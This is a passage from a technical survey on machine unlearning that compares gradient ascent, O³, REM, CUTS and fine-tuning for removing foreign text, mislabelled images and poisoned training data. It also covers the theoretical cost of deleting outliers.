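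They removed one set at a time by gradient ascent, in batches of 32, so a full pass over a set took 16 steps. After each step they measured the set's average generalised exposure and the model's BLEU score on test data. BLEU rates a translation by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. The model's score started at about 26, which means its translations conveyed the gist but contained grammatical errors.

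Foreign strings took longer to unlearn than ordinary sentence pairs. After one pass, their average exposure was still above 1 bit, so the model still assigned them higher probability than random strings it had never seen. BLEU barely fell, but because the strings were not completely removed, this does not show how much complete removal would lower translation quality. The exposure of the ordinary pairs dropped quickly to its minimum, and translation quality dropped with it. The reference model translates about as well as the original, so removing those pairs did not have to lower quality.

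### Why ordinary sentences forget together

Baluta and colleagues attribute both results to how each step affects examples outside its batch. A step on 32 sentence pairs also raises the loss on the other 480, so one pass can raise the loss on each pair up to 16 times. A step on 32 random strings affects the other strings much less, so the loss on each string rises mainly in the step that includes it.

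To test the explanation, Baluta and colleagues took each sentence pair in one forget set and found the ten closest pairs in another, using distances between the reference model's internal representations. They then removed the first set and tracked the exposure of these neighbours. The neighbours' exposure also fell, even before BLEU did, although gradient ascent never used them. When the researchers repeated this with the closest pairs in the test data, which the model had not trained on, exposure fell by 0.1 at most. They conclude that removal may mainly affect similar examples that the model has memorised, and that similarity alone is not enough for an example to be affected.

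The experiment is good evidence that forgetting spreads to other training examples, but weaker evidence that it spreads to similar ones in particular. The neighbours made up 421 or 424 of the 512 pairs in the second set, depending on which set was removed, so most pairs counted as similar. Comparing the closest pairs with the most distant ones would have been a better test. The description is also inconsistent about whether the neighbours came from the set with one copy or the set with ten.

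Exposure for unseen sentence pairs can stay the same even when removal makes the model worse at translating them, because exposure compares each pair with others from the same test data. If the loss on all of them rises in proportion, their exposure doesn't change. BLEU on the test data fell, so the model did become worse at translating unseen sentences.

A simple approximation describes how damage spreads. If a small gradient ascent step of size η raises the loss L on text x, the loss on another text y changes by about

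η · ∇L(x) · ∇L(y)

where the second dot is the inner product of the two gradients. The loss on y rises if the gradients point in similar directions and hardly changes if they are perpendicular. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* derives a similar rule for linear regression. When gradient ascent removes one example, the extra loss on a retained example, compared with retraining, grows with the square of its alignment with the removed one. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* therefore predicts four times the damage for twice the alignment. Random strings probably do little damage because their gradients have little in common with those of German and English sentences, although Baluta and colleagues did not measure this.

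### Repetition, difficulty and when to stop

Text with more copies in the training data generally had higher exposure before removal. To check whether the particular sentences explained this, Baluta and colleagues trained a second model in which the three ordinary sets swapped their numbers of copies. The results depended on the number of copies rather than the sentences. Among the random strings, exposure rose between one copy and ten, with no visible rise beyond that at 100.

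An example's difficulty here is its expected loss under the reference model, so a difficult sentence is one that a model predicts badly without having seen it. Difficulty was only weakly related to memorisation for sentences with one copy, but strongly related for sentences with 100 copies. This makes sense because a model has to memorise a difficult sentence to predict it well, but not an easy one.

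Unlearning the most difficult third of the sentences gave a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality than unlearning the easiest third, and it overshot less. Elsewhere, Baluta and colleagues write that removing more difficult examples does more damage, which contradicts these results. If the results are right, difficult sentences behave a little more like random strings than easy ones do.

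Stopping unlearning early helps with ordinary sentences. After a full pass, the spread of their losses was very different from the spread under the reference model. The two were closer when Baluta and colleagues stopped at the first step where average exposure fell below 0.5. A developer without a reference model could apply the same rule using relative exposure.

### Coherent text has neighbours

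Most foreign text that ends up in a training set by accident is coherent, like medical letters among legal contracts. It shares grammar, vocabulary and facts with the text that should stay, so the result for random strings may not apply to it.

Tests on larger models support this concern. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They removed each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on the Llama model, including the drops in accuracy on a multiple-choice test about the passages.

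| Text | Perplexity multiplied by | Drop in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 |
| Other passages on the same subject | 3.80 | 3.6 |
| Passages on other subjects | 2.42 | 2.9 |

Damage decreased with distance but remained large. On a logarithmic scale, the rise for unrelated subjects was a little over half the rise for the forget set. If removing random strings caused similar damage, Baluta and colleagues would have seen a clear fall in BLEU. However, the passages are not strictly foreign, because Wikipedia is a normal part of a language model's training data. No published experiment appears to compare random strings with coherent foreign text in the same model.

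The choice of method matters at least as much as distance. Two gentler methods that Su and colleagues tested multiplied the forget set's perplexity by only 1.05 to 1.65. They also did less damage elsewhere, perhaps partly because they removed less.

*RippleBench* (2025) found much more local effects with methods designed to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Models failed the questions targeted for removal but did much better on questions about closely related concepts. For one method, the pattern was almost the same in four model families, which suggests that the spread depends more on the method than on the model.

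Unlearning also affects retained data more when it is closer to the forgotten data. In *GONE* (2026), after unlearning, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B assigned about 10 percentage points less probability to the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones than to the least similar. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found that answers changed more for retained examples closer to the forget set.

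A single overall score can miss such damage. *RA²* (2026) describes models that score close to the original on a general knowledge test but fail at harmless tasks related to the removed subject. BLEU could similarly miss damage from removing random strings. The real text most like these strings is probably serial numbers, product codes and web addresses, which contribute little to a score for translated sentences. An experiment with canaries should therefore also test whether the model can still copy these identifiers and addresses correctly.

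Su and colleagues also tried to predict damage before removal, using 80 features of the texts, such as the distance between the forget set and the text that should stay. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictor explained about 82% of the variation in relative damage on subjects it had not trained on. On a final held-out subject, the best predictor explained 71%. Such predictions could help developers decide whether a batch of foreign text is isolated enough to remove with a simple method.

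Coherent text can also be harder to forget completely than a random string, which has no related facts from which a model could rebuild it. *UIPE* (2025) compared a model trained on the forget set alone with one trained on the forget set and related facts. After unlearning, the second model reproduced more of the forget set because it could reconstruct the missing content from what it had retained.

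### What retained data can and cannot repair

Baluta and colleagues used no retained data during removal, and they suggest that training on it at the same time might be necessary for ordinary sentences. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out when this can help. They consider one small step that must raise the loss on the forget set by a required amount. Whether the step can avoid raising the loss on the retain set depends on the angle between the two sets' average gradients. Damage is unavoidable when

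cos(angle) > √(1 − q²)

where q is the required rise as a fraction of the largest rise that a step of that length could achieve. Gradient ascent always takes the largest rise, so q is 1 and any positive cosine means damage. A developer who accepts 60% of the largest rise can avoid damage up to a cosine of 0.8, by choosing a direction that takes the retain set into account. Foreign text with a cosine near zero leaves plenty of room for such a step. The result covers average loss over a single small step, so individual retained examples can still suffer, and the angle changes as removal proceeds.

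Training on retained data during removal sometimes fails to preserve a model's other knowledge. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports results on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or books from a language model. Gradient ascent alone reduced the score for retained knowledge to zero for both news and books. When it was combined with training on retained data, the score for news fell only from 55.5 to 46.0, but the score for books fell from 69.1 to 0.4.

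*Forgetting Has Neighbors* gives one reason why retained data may not be enough. In a simple model that trains towards random labels on the forget set, adding the whole retain set restores correct predictions on the retained examples. But new inputs that resemble the forget set can still get wrong predictions, because the retained examples do not fully determine the model's predictions on those inputs.

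Developers often have no access to the retained data. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that a method given only the trained model and the forget set cannot always match retraining. In their simplest example, a learner puts its boundary at the leftmost positive point. Two datasets that share this point but have different next positive points produce the same model. After the shared point is deleted, retraining would put the boundary in a different place for each dataset, and the original model contains no information about which place is right.

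This problem only partly applies to random strings, because the developer can use fresh strings to set the stopping point without any retained data, as with relative exposure. To do the same for coherent foreign text, the developer would need unseen text of the same kind.

### Requests to remove text the model never saw

People who request the removal of personal data usually cannot know which details a model has memorised, so their requests may include text that was never in the training data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested the effect of including such text on LLaMA-2-7B, using questions and answers about 200 invented authors. For each of 20 authors, the model was trained on ten question-answer pairs. One removal request covered five of these ten pairs per author. A second request added five pairs per author that were not in the training data. The next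 table shows the results after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

| Measure | Before removal | Memorised pairs only | With never-seen pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of requested, memorised answers | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Probability of memorised answers about the same authors, not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Probability of answers about the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
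| Word overlap with the correct answers about those 180 authors | 0.991 | 0.640 | 0.609 |

The two requests removed the memorised answers about equally well, but the second lowered the probability of retained answers much more. The gap in the wording of the answers was much smaller, about three points, so the gap in probability probably overstates what a user would notice.

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the gradients. A memorised answer has a specific target, and its gradient overlaps little with that of the retained data. A never-seen answer leaves nothing specific to erase, so gradient ascent mostly weakens the general abilities the model uses to answer such questions. Never-seen answers made up 54%, 68% and 91% of three automatically generated forget sets, and the loss on retained data rose by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53 respectively. The sets also differed in other ways, so the share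 of never-seen answers may not explain the whole increase.

The never-seen pairs have the same format and subject as the retained data. Unlearning a never-seen random string might do less harm because its gradient probably overlaps less with that of ordinary text, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. In either case, it is sensible to measure exposure first and leave out any text to which the model assigns no higher probability than to comparable unseen text. Methods with a fixed target have some built-in protection. Liu and colleagues point out that an example needs no unlearning if the model's output on it already matches Forsaken's target.

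The table also gives evidence about the neighbour effect. When the request covered only memorised pairs, the other answers about the same authors fell to 0.624, barely lower than the 0.658 for different authors. Forgetting spread to ordinary training text in general and affected the most closely related facts only slightly more. This fits the doubt about Baluta and colleagues' neighbours, most of which were other ordinary sentences. Removing part of a person's data therefore does not reliably remove the rest.

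Kim and colleagues therefore prompt the model for information about the person, then for further details, and build the forget set from answers that recur consistently. This approach needs a known subject, so it would not find a stray password whose owner and context are unknown.

### A series of requests

Small losses in usefulness add up over repeated unlearning requests. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, calculates that a 3% loss per request could reduce a model's usefulness by up to 45% after 20 requests.

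*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents O³, a four-step method that treats each unlearning request as a separate task and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

1. It trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to give random labels or refusals in response to the text that the model should forget.
2. For each new request, it updates the same adapter, with a penalty that steers the changes away from directions that the previous request used.
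3. It trains a detector to recognise text that resembles the forget set of each request.
4. When a user enters a prompt, the detector assigns it a weight w between 0 and 1, depending on how closely it resembles any of the forget sets.

For a model's weight matrix W with input h and adapter AB, the output becomes Wh + w · ABh. An unrelated prompt gets a weight w near 0, so the answer is almost the same as the original model's. Gao and colleagues call the forget set "in-distribution", because the detector learns from it, and call everything else "out-of-distribution". In unlearning experiments, "out-of-distribution" usually has the opposite meaning and refers to the foreign data to be removed.

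O³ was tested on LLaMA2-7B with three successive requests to forget invented authors. After the third request, accuracy had fallen from 85.3% to 15.5% on the forget set, but only from 85.8% to 84.9% on retained authors. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set to 17.1%, but also lowered it to 19.0% on retained authors and to zero on questions about real authors. The closest competing method, which needed retained data, reached 17.4% on the forget set and 82.3% on retained authors. O³ did less well at forgetting categories of user requests, such as those about travel, where accuracy on the forget set was still 40.6% after three rounds.

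A detector should be able to recognize foreign text, since it differs clearly from what users normally enter. But Gao and colleagues removed school subjects, invented authors and request categories, not accidental insertions. A request to remove one short string would also give the detector very little training data.

More fundamentally, O³ blocks access to the memorised text without removing it. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the adapter and recover the original model. O³ may be acceptable when users can reach the model only through its provider, but it does not produce a model like one that never trained on the text.

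## Removing mislabelled data when the right label should return

A developer who removes a stray password from a language model only needs the model to stop reproducing it, but one who removes a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" also wants the model to classify the photograph as a cat. Suppose unlearning leaves a CIFAR-10 classifier with equal probabilities for all ten classes on 200 mislabelled photographs. A membership test will classify nearly all of them as non-members, so the forgetting rate will be close to 100%. Yet if the model picks among the classes at random, it will be right for only about 20 of them. The main measure for labelling errors is therefore accuracy on the mislabelled examples, scored against their correct labels.

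### A different target for Forsaken

In the experiments with skirts and customer reviews, Forsaken's target was the original model's average output on unseen foreign examples. Liu and colleagues also relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures from class 5 as class 3, which in the usual numbering means labelling dogs as cats. For this experiment, they based the target on the model's outputs on the original data without the wrong labels, so that Forsaken would push the model's output for the relabelled dogs towards "dog" rather than towards uncertainty.

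The reported share of training data that was relabelled is 2%, 4% or 10%. Compared with full retraining, the wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 1 point and recall by 8.4 points. Recall is the share of a class's pictures that the model assigns to that class. Forsaken improved recall but not accuracy, while gradient subtraction and SISA improved neither.

The two losses are consistent if the recall figure refers to dogs. Dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures, so an 8.4-point drop in their recall lowers overall accuracy by 0.84 points. Correctly classifying some of those dogs again should raise accuracy slightly, but it did not rise, so Forsaken probably caused a similar number of new errors in other classes.

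Liu and colleagues define recall as the share of positive predictions that are correct, which is precision, so it is unclear which of the two they measured. They also do not say what the percentages refer to. They may refer to the dogs alone, because dogs are exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. Relabelling 10% of the whole training set would therefore leave no dog with its right label, and the damage would be much larger than 1 point.

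Forsaken could use one target here because every relabelled picture showed a dog. If pictures were mislabelled at random, the developer would need to know the right class of each, and could then correct the labels and train a little longer. With only two classes, knowing that a label is wrong is enough to identify the right one, whereas with ten classes it leaves nine possibilities. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* includes a two-class test on medical images that either do or do not show tumour tissue. SCRUB, a method that pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, did much better on this test than on tasks with many classes.

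### The interclass confusion test

An experimenter who swaps labels between two classes knows exactly which mistake the model should stop making. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) uses this in a four-step test.

1. Choose two classes and draw the same number of training pictures from each. Similar classes make the test harder, so the CIFAR-10 version uses cats and dogs.
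2. Swap the labels of the chosen pictures and train the original model on the whole training set.
3. Apply the unlearning method, with the relabelled pictures as the forget set.
4. Count the cats that the model calls dogs and the dogs that it calls cats, first in the forget set and then among unseen pictures.

Calling a cat a frog does not count as a confusion. A model that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time but makes the mistake being counted only 10% of the time. A ruined model can therefore score well, so the count should be reported alongside general accuracy.

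In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 4,000 of the 40,000 training pictures. They compared retraining with fine-tuning only the last layers of a 110-layer network on the retain set.

| Model | Confusions in the forget set, of 4,000 | Confusions among unseen pictures, of 2,000 | Error on all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 (75%) | 927 (46%) | 16.00% |
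| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 1,226 (31%) | 335 (17%) | 10.24% |
| Last 50 layers fine-tuned | 569 (14%) | 229 (11%) | 9.25% |
| Retrained | 390 (10%) | 184 (9%) | 9.33% |

The retrained model confuses about the same share of the forget set as of unseen pictures, because it trained on neither. It still makes some mistakes, so unlearning should not aim for zero. After fine-tuning ten layers, the share in the forget set is nearly twice the share among unseen pictures, which means the model still retains individual wrong labels. Its share among unseen pictures is also well above the retrained model's, so it has kept some of the general confusion too. With 50 layers fine-tuned, the error on all test pictures matches the retrained model's, but the model still confuses 179 more pictures in the forget set than the retrained model does, which test accuracy alone would not show.

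The original model scored 46% on unseen pictures, close to a coin toss. Half the cats and half the dogs had swapped labels, so the model never learned to tell them apart. Goel and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method must be able to learn as well as erase, and expect methods that ignore the retain set to do badly on this test. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich's proof about suppressed features supports this conclusion.

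As a control, Goel and colleagues gave random wrong labels to the same number of pictures, drawn from all classes. Errors on the forget set revealed incomplete forgetting about as well as they did with swapped labels. On unseen pictures, however, the random labels had hardly any effect unless the forget set was far larger, because unrelated errors do not teach the model a rule. Random mislabelling therefore tests whether a model has forgotten individual labels, while swapped labels also test whether it has dropped a mistaken rule.

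Swapping labels also permits a sharper membership test. For a cat labelled "dog", the test compares the probability the model gives "dog" with the probability it gives "dog" for cats that were not in its training data. Random mislabels have no common wrong class, so this comparison is not possible for them, and an ordinary membership test did no better than chance on them.

An unlearning method can look complete on one test and incomplete on another. When Goel and colleagues removed a whole class, retraining only the final layer looked as complete as retraining the full network. When they removed data with swapped labels, the same method left much of the confusion between classes in place. Even passing the interclass confusion test does not prove that unlearning is complete, because the test measures only one known mistake.

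### When retraining stops being the standard

So far the forget set has contained every wrong label. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* uses the term corrective unlearning for repairing a model when only some of the wrong labels have been identified. The repaired model should give right answers on the affected kind of input and remain as accurate as before on everything else. Privacy is not a requirement, so it is acceptable if an observer can tell that a picture was once in the training set.

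When only some of the mislabelled examples have been identified, retraining is no longer the standard, because the retain set still contains the undiscovered errors. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that the task becomes harder as the discovery rate falls. The best possible result is a model retrained without any of the bad data, which only an experimenter who knows every error can build. Experiments can then measure how low the discovery rate can go before a method's accuracy on affected inputs falls below, say, 90% of that model's.

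The experiments covered two kinds of error. One was the swap between cat and dog labels, which affected 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The other was data poisoning, in which an attacker adds a small visual pattern to some training pictures and gives them all the same wrong label, so that the model learns to connect the pattern with that label. The poisoning affected 1% of the training set, or 500 pictures.

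Retraining steadily reduced the confusion between cats and dogs as the discovery rate rose, but it did not help against poisoning until the developers had found more than 80% of the bad pictures. So about 100 undiscovered pictures among 50,000 were enough for the model to learn the pattern again.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) gave the opposite result. This method shrinks the weights that affect the loss on the forget set far more than the loss on the retain set. It removed the effect of the pattern when only 10% of the bad pictures had been identified, and took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 50 for retraining. However, it lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 pictures by 8.9 points and did not correct the confusion between cats and dogs.

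Tuning a method is awkward here because a developer without the right labels cannot measure accuracy against them, which matters most. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* proposes averaging the accuracy on validation data and the share of forget-set examples whose predicted class has changed. This works well with two classes, but with ten, changing the prediction for a mislabelled cat from "dog" to "frog" counts as much as changing it to "cat", so a high score is weaker evidence of correction.

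A small number of wrong labels can also go unnoticed. When the swap affected only 0.2% of CIFAR-100, accuracy on unseen pictures of the two classes, maples and oaks, hardly changed. But the models still gave wrong answers on the swapped training pictures, and the removal methods differed clearly in how many they corrected. Experimenters should therefore report results for unseen pictures and swapped training pictures separately, as in the interclass confusion test.

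### Why the structure of the errors matters

Schoepf and colleagues classify these problems by the discovery rate and the statistical regularity of the bad data. Regularity is low for random mislabelling, medium for swapped classes, and high for a planted pattern with a fixed wrong label. To measure it, they suggest leaving one bad example out of training, varying how many of the others are included, and recording how often the resulting models still predict the wrong label for the missing example. A model that did not train on a frog randomly labelled "ship" will rarely give it that label, but a model trained on enough pictures with the planted pattern will almost always give the wrong label to another picture that has it.

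Methods that target a few responsible weights fail when the errors have low regularity. Suppose one picture shows a frog labelled "ship" and another a horse labelled "cat". These errors have nothing in common, so training does not push the network to store them in the same place, and the weights that store them also help it classify ordinary pictures. Shrinking only a few weights therefore leaves most of the errors in place, while shrinking enough to remove them damages the whole model.

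The evidence from SSD supports this explanation. Its importance ratios reached about 800 for a few weights when the forget set had the planted pattern, but stayed below 200 for the swapped cats and dogs. Potion extends SSD by shrinking more weights until the model stops predicting the wrong labels. In Schoepf and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment, Potion reduced average accuracy on clean test pictures from 90% to 53%, mainly because it failed on the less regular errors.

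When labelling errors are highly regular, the ones that developers miss can cause trouble. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 mislabelled pictures, and developers find and remove 900 before retraining the model. If the wrong labels are random, the new model may memorise the 100 remaining errors, but it can still classify the 900 removed pictures correctly. If the mislabelled pictures share a pattern, the model can learn the whole rule from the remaining 100. It will then misclassify the 900 removed pictures and any new picture that contains the pattern.

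### Redirecting errors into spare capacity

Fine-tuning on the retain set can bring back undiscovered errors, but skipping it damages the model. Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), a four-step method from Schoepf and colleagues, is designed to control where the network stores the errors it relearns.

1. *Expand.* REM adds new, randomly initialised channels to the trained network.
2. *Remove.* It raises the loss on the forget set in the old part of the network, with a gentler relative of gradient ascent, until the model gives fewer than 20% of these examples their wrong labels. This step does not use the retain set, and it lowers general accuracy.
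3. *Repair and redirect.* It trains both parts together on all the training data, including the discovered errors with their wrong labels. Every example passes through the whole old part, but through only a random fifth of the new part. The forget-set examples all use the same fifth. Meanwhile, REM keeps raising the loss on the forget set in the old part.
4. *Drop.* It discards the new part.

The common route gives the network an easy place to store the pattern that the discovered errors share. An undiscovered error has a random route, which overlaps with the common one by a fifth on average. If the error contains the same pattern, the network can therefore partly fit its wrong label using the channels that REM will discard. Meanwhile, training on clean examples repairs the old part.

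The main experiment used 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and a network with half the usual capacity. Schoepf and colleagues measured accuracy on the corrupted training pictures against their correct labels, then multiplied it by accuracy on clean test pictures. They averaged this product over ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%, and the three levels of regularity.

| Method | Right label on corrupted pictures | Accuracy on clean test pictures | Product |
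|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 |
| Retraining on the retain set | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |

General accuracy differs little between methods, so nearly all of REM's lead comes from restoring correct labels. Gradient ascent beats retraining because it never trains on the undiscovered errors. Results differ greatly between kinds of error, which the averages don't show. The next table gives REM's product at several discovery rates.

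| Kind of error | No unlearning | 10% found | 50% found | 100% found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 45.0 | 58.0 | 68.3 | 77.2 |
| Labels swapped between two classes | 36.8 | 41.4 | 62.6 | 74.3 |
| Planted pattern | 13.4 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

REM can remove the effect of a planted pattern when only 10% of the pictures containing it have been found. It helps far less with swapped classes, where finding 10% of the errors raises the score by less than 5 points. Cats labelled "dog" have no feature that sets them apart from other cats, so REM has difficulty steering the undiscovered ones into the channels it discards. Schoepf and colleagues describe REM as performing strongly across the whole map, but it is unlikely to help much when developers have just begun to find a systematic confusion.

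The redirection also contributes less than expected from the design. Schoepf and colleagues replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, while still raising the loss on the forget set, and this simpler version scored 69.8. Its 3.6-point difference from REM is uncertain, since the standard errors were 1.4 points for REM and 1.9 for the simpler version. Step 2 alone scored 56.4, so most of the gain came from repairing the model without letting it relearn the discovered errors.

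Network size affects the scores too. A full-size network memorised more of the wrong labels and scored 13.8 without unlearning. REM raised that to 59.7, compared with 44.2 for gradient ascent and 40.4 for retraining. REM scored 73.3 and gradient ascent 67.1 on a vision transformer (a different kind of image network) trained on photographs of house numbers.

REM needs the complete training set, which developers may no longer have. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a method for that case, called CUTS. The developer collects a small set of similar pictures and deliberately gives them the suspected kind of error. Fine-tuning the faulty model on this set makes its fault worse, and the change in the weights indicates the direction of the fault. CUTS then moves the weights the opposite way:

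corrected weights = faulty weights − α · (fine-tuned weights − faulty weights)

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and α is 2, the corrected weight is 0.44. For a planted pattern, CUTS chooses the smallest α at which the pattern works on at most 1% of the collected pictures. Mozafari and colleagues report that CUTS nearly eliminated the effect of such patterns and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The result for random labels is surprising, since new pictures contain no information about which training pictures had wrong labels. It suggests that learning from random labels also moves the weights in a common direction. CUTS is a tool for correction rather than privacy because it does not target any particular training example.

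### Unlearning compared with fine-tuning for noisy labels

In *Forget or Fine-tune?* (August 2026), de Santana and Cordeiro concluded that simple fine-tuning on the remaining data is often enough to correct labelling errors. They compared it with gradient ascent, random labelling, SalUn and MUNBa, whose updates are meant to balance forgetting against keeping the retained data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a standard image network for 200 passes through the noisy data, then applied each method for 10 passes. In most experiments, the forget set contained every wrong label. They measured running time and accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three runs.

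On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped between similar classes, the noisy model reached 89.4% accuracy and retraining reached 93.3%. Fine-tuning reached 92.8%, slightly more than the three elaborate methods, which scored between 92.2% and 92.6%. With random errors in 20% of the labels, fine-tuning, random labelling and SalUn were nearly tied. MUNBa was clearly better only when 80% of the labels were random, where it reached 79.7%, about three points above fine-tuning.

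Fine-tuning did worse when the errors depended on the content of each picture, as they often do when people label ambiguous images. On CIFAR-100, random labelling beat fine-tuning by 1.3 to 3.7 points, depending on the amount of noise, though results varied a lot between runs. With half the labels affected, random labelling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10.

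The largest test used Food-101N, a collection of about 310,000 food photographs from the web, with an estimated 20% of labels wrong. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Method | Test accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 71.30% | – |
| Retraining | 74.19% | 422 |
| Random labelling | 73.10% | 41 |
| SalUn | 72.86% | 45 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.84% | 36 |
| MUNBa | 72.75% | 91 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.19% | 9 |

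Four methods recovered between half and two thirds of the accuracy that retraining gained, in a fraction of the time. Their results are too close to rank them from one run. Gradient ascent achieved nothing here, although it beat retraining in Schoepf and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that its learning rate on the CIFAR datasets was 130 times lower than the other methods', to keep it stable. De Santana and Cordeiro also did not tune the methods for each type of noise.

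Random labelling works even though it teaches the model more wrong labels, because the new labels break up the memorised errors while the retained data supply the right answers for new pictures. Test accuracy does not measure how the model labels the mislabelled pictures themselves. Schoepf and colleagues measured this and found that a related method, which pushes outputs on the forget set towards those of an untrained network, gave the right label for only 46% of the corrupted pictures. A developer who cares about those pictures, for instance because users will submit them again, should test the model on them directly.

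Finding only some of the wrong labels did less harm when the errors were random than when they were planted patterns. When de Santana and Cordeiro gave three of the methods between 25% and 100% of the wrong labels, accuracy rose steadily with the share provided, and even partial lists beat the noisy model's accuracy. This fits the idea that a leftover random error mainly affects its own picture. They did not test the opposite mistake, in which a detection program flags correct labels as wrong.

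They also tested foreign pictures, which have no right label, and describe replacing 30% or 60% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures. The model trained with the foreign pictures reached 95.11% in both cases, while retraining without them reached 93.77% and 90.98%. They conclude that foreign pictures can help a network learn useful features despite their labels, so developers may do better to leave them in.

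The figures behind this exception, which would be an important one, are inconsistent. The noisy model's accuracy is identical with 35,000 and 20,000 proper CIFAR-10 pictures, although fewer should normally mean lower accuracy. Retraining with about 20,000 correctly labelled pictures reached 90.98% in one condition but only 75.64% in another, where 30% of the pictures were foreign and another 30% had wrong labels. Before deciding to keep foreign pictures, developers should therefore compare models trained with and without them on their own data, using the same number of training steps for both.

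## The worst-case cost of removing outliers

Every experiment described so far tested a few methods on a few forget sets, using the membership tests and probes available at the time. A formal guarantee covers every forget set up to a certain size and every test an attacker could run, including tests not yet invented, but it holds only for models simple enough to prove things about. Because the guarantee must hold for the worst possible forget set, theorists treat outliers as the hard case, although experiments mostly found foreign data less damaging to remove.

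### Two objectives and two kinds of capacity

Allouah and colleagues measure the gap between unlearning and retraining with the Rényi divergence. Like the ε in the earlier definition, it is zero when two distributions of models are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Their unlearning procedure adds random noise to the weights, so they add the same noise to the retrained model before comparing the two.

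Such a guarantee leaves open how accurate the unlearned model is and how long the removal takes. Allouah and colleagues define two objectives for accuracy. As before, A is the training procedure, U the unlearning procedure, D the training set, F the forget set and χ the task's distribution. D contains n examples, of which at most f must be removed. err(θ) is the average loss of model θ on new data from χ, minus the lowest average loss that any choice of weights can reach.

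In-distribution objective = E over D ~ χⁿ of [ max over F ⊆ D, |F| ≤ f, of err( U(A(D), F) ) ]

Out-of-distribution objective = E over R ~ χⁿ⁻ᶠ of [ max over any F, |F| ≤ f, of err( U(A(R ∪ F), F) ) ]

The first lets an adversary choose which ordinary examples to delete, such as the 100 tallest people in a dataset of heights. The second lets the adversary make up the forget set before training starts, for example by inserting a person ten kilometres tall.

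Deletion capacity is the largest number of examples, f, that a method can remove within a limit. Capacity by error requires the objective to stay at or below a chosen value α, and capacity by computing time requires the work to fit into a time budget T. Either one is easy to maximise alone. Full retraining keeps the error low but can exceed the time budget, and a fixed model that never depended on the data needs no time to unlearn but is useless. Allouah and colleagues count training and unlearning time together, because a developer could otherwise train a model on every possible subset in advance and then unlearn instantly.

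### Continuing from the old weights

The basic algorithm has three steps.

1. Train on all the data until the weights are within a small, fixed distance of the optimum, the point where the average loss is lowest.
2. When a removal request arrives, start from these weights and continue optimising on the retain set alone, until they are just as close to the retain set's optimum.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every weight.

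A model retrained from scratch would end up near the same optimum, so the two models are close together before noise is added. If r is the distance between them and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the Rényi divergence of order q between the noisy models is q·r²/(2σ²). The algorithm stops optimising when r is small enough for this divergence to meet the guarantee. The noise accounts for at most half of the permitted error.

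Nothing in this argument depends on what the forget set contains, so an outlier cannot weaken the guarantee. It can only make step 2 take longer. With gradient descent on a model with d weights, the time for step 2 is at most proportional to

n · d · log( 1 + (d / (αε)) · s² )

where s is the distance between the optimum on all the data and the optimum on the retain set.

Mean estimation shows how large s can get. The model is a single point θ, and the loss on a data point z is half the squared distance from θ to z, so the optimum is the mean of the data. If one of 1,000 points lies 10,000 units from the mean of the other 999, removing it moves the optimum by 10,000/1,000, or 10 units.

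Suppose each optimisation step removes 10% of the remaining distance to the new mean, the result must be within 0.01 of that mean, and a fresh start would begin 1 unit away.

| Outlier's distance from the other points' mean | Shift of the optimum | Steps from the old model | Steps from a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 22 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 66 | 44 |
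| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 44 |

Beyond 1,000 units, the old model is a worse starting point than a fresh one, and removing a single example takes more computation than retraining. In their talk slides, Allouah and colleagues give this as the main reason standard methods fail on out-of-distribution data.

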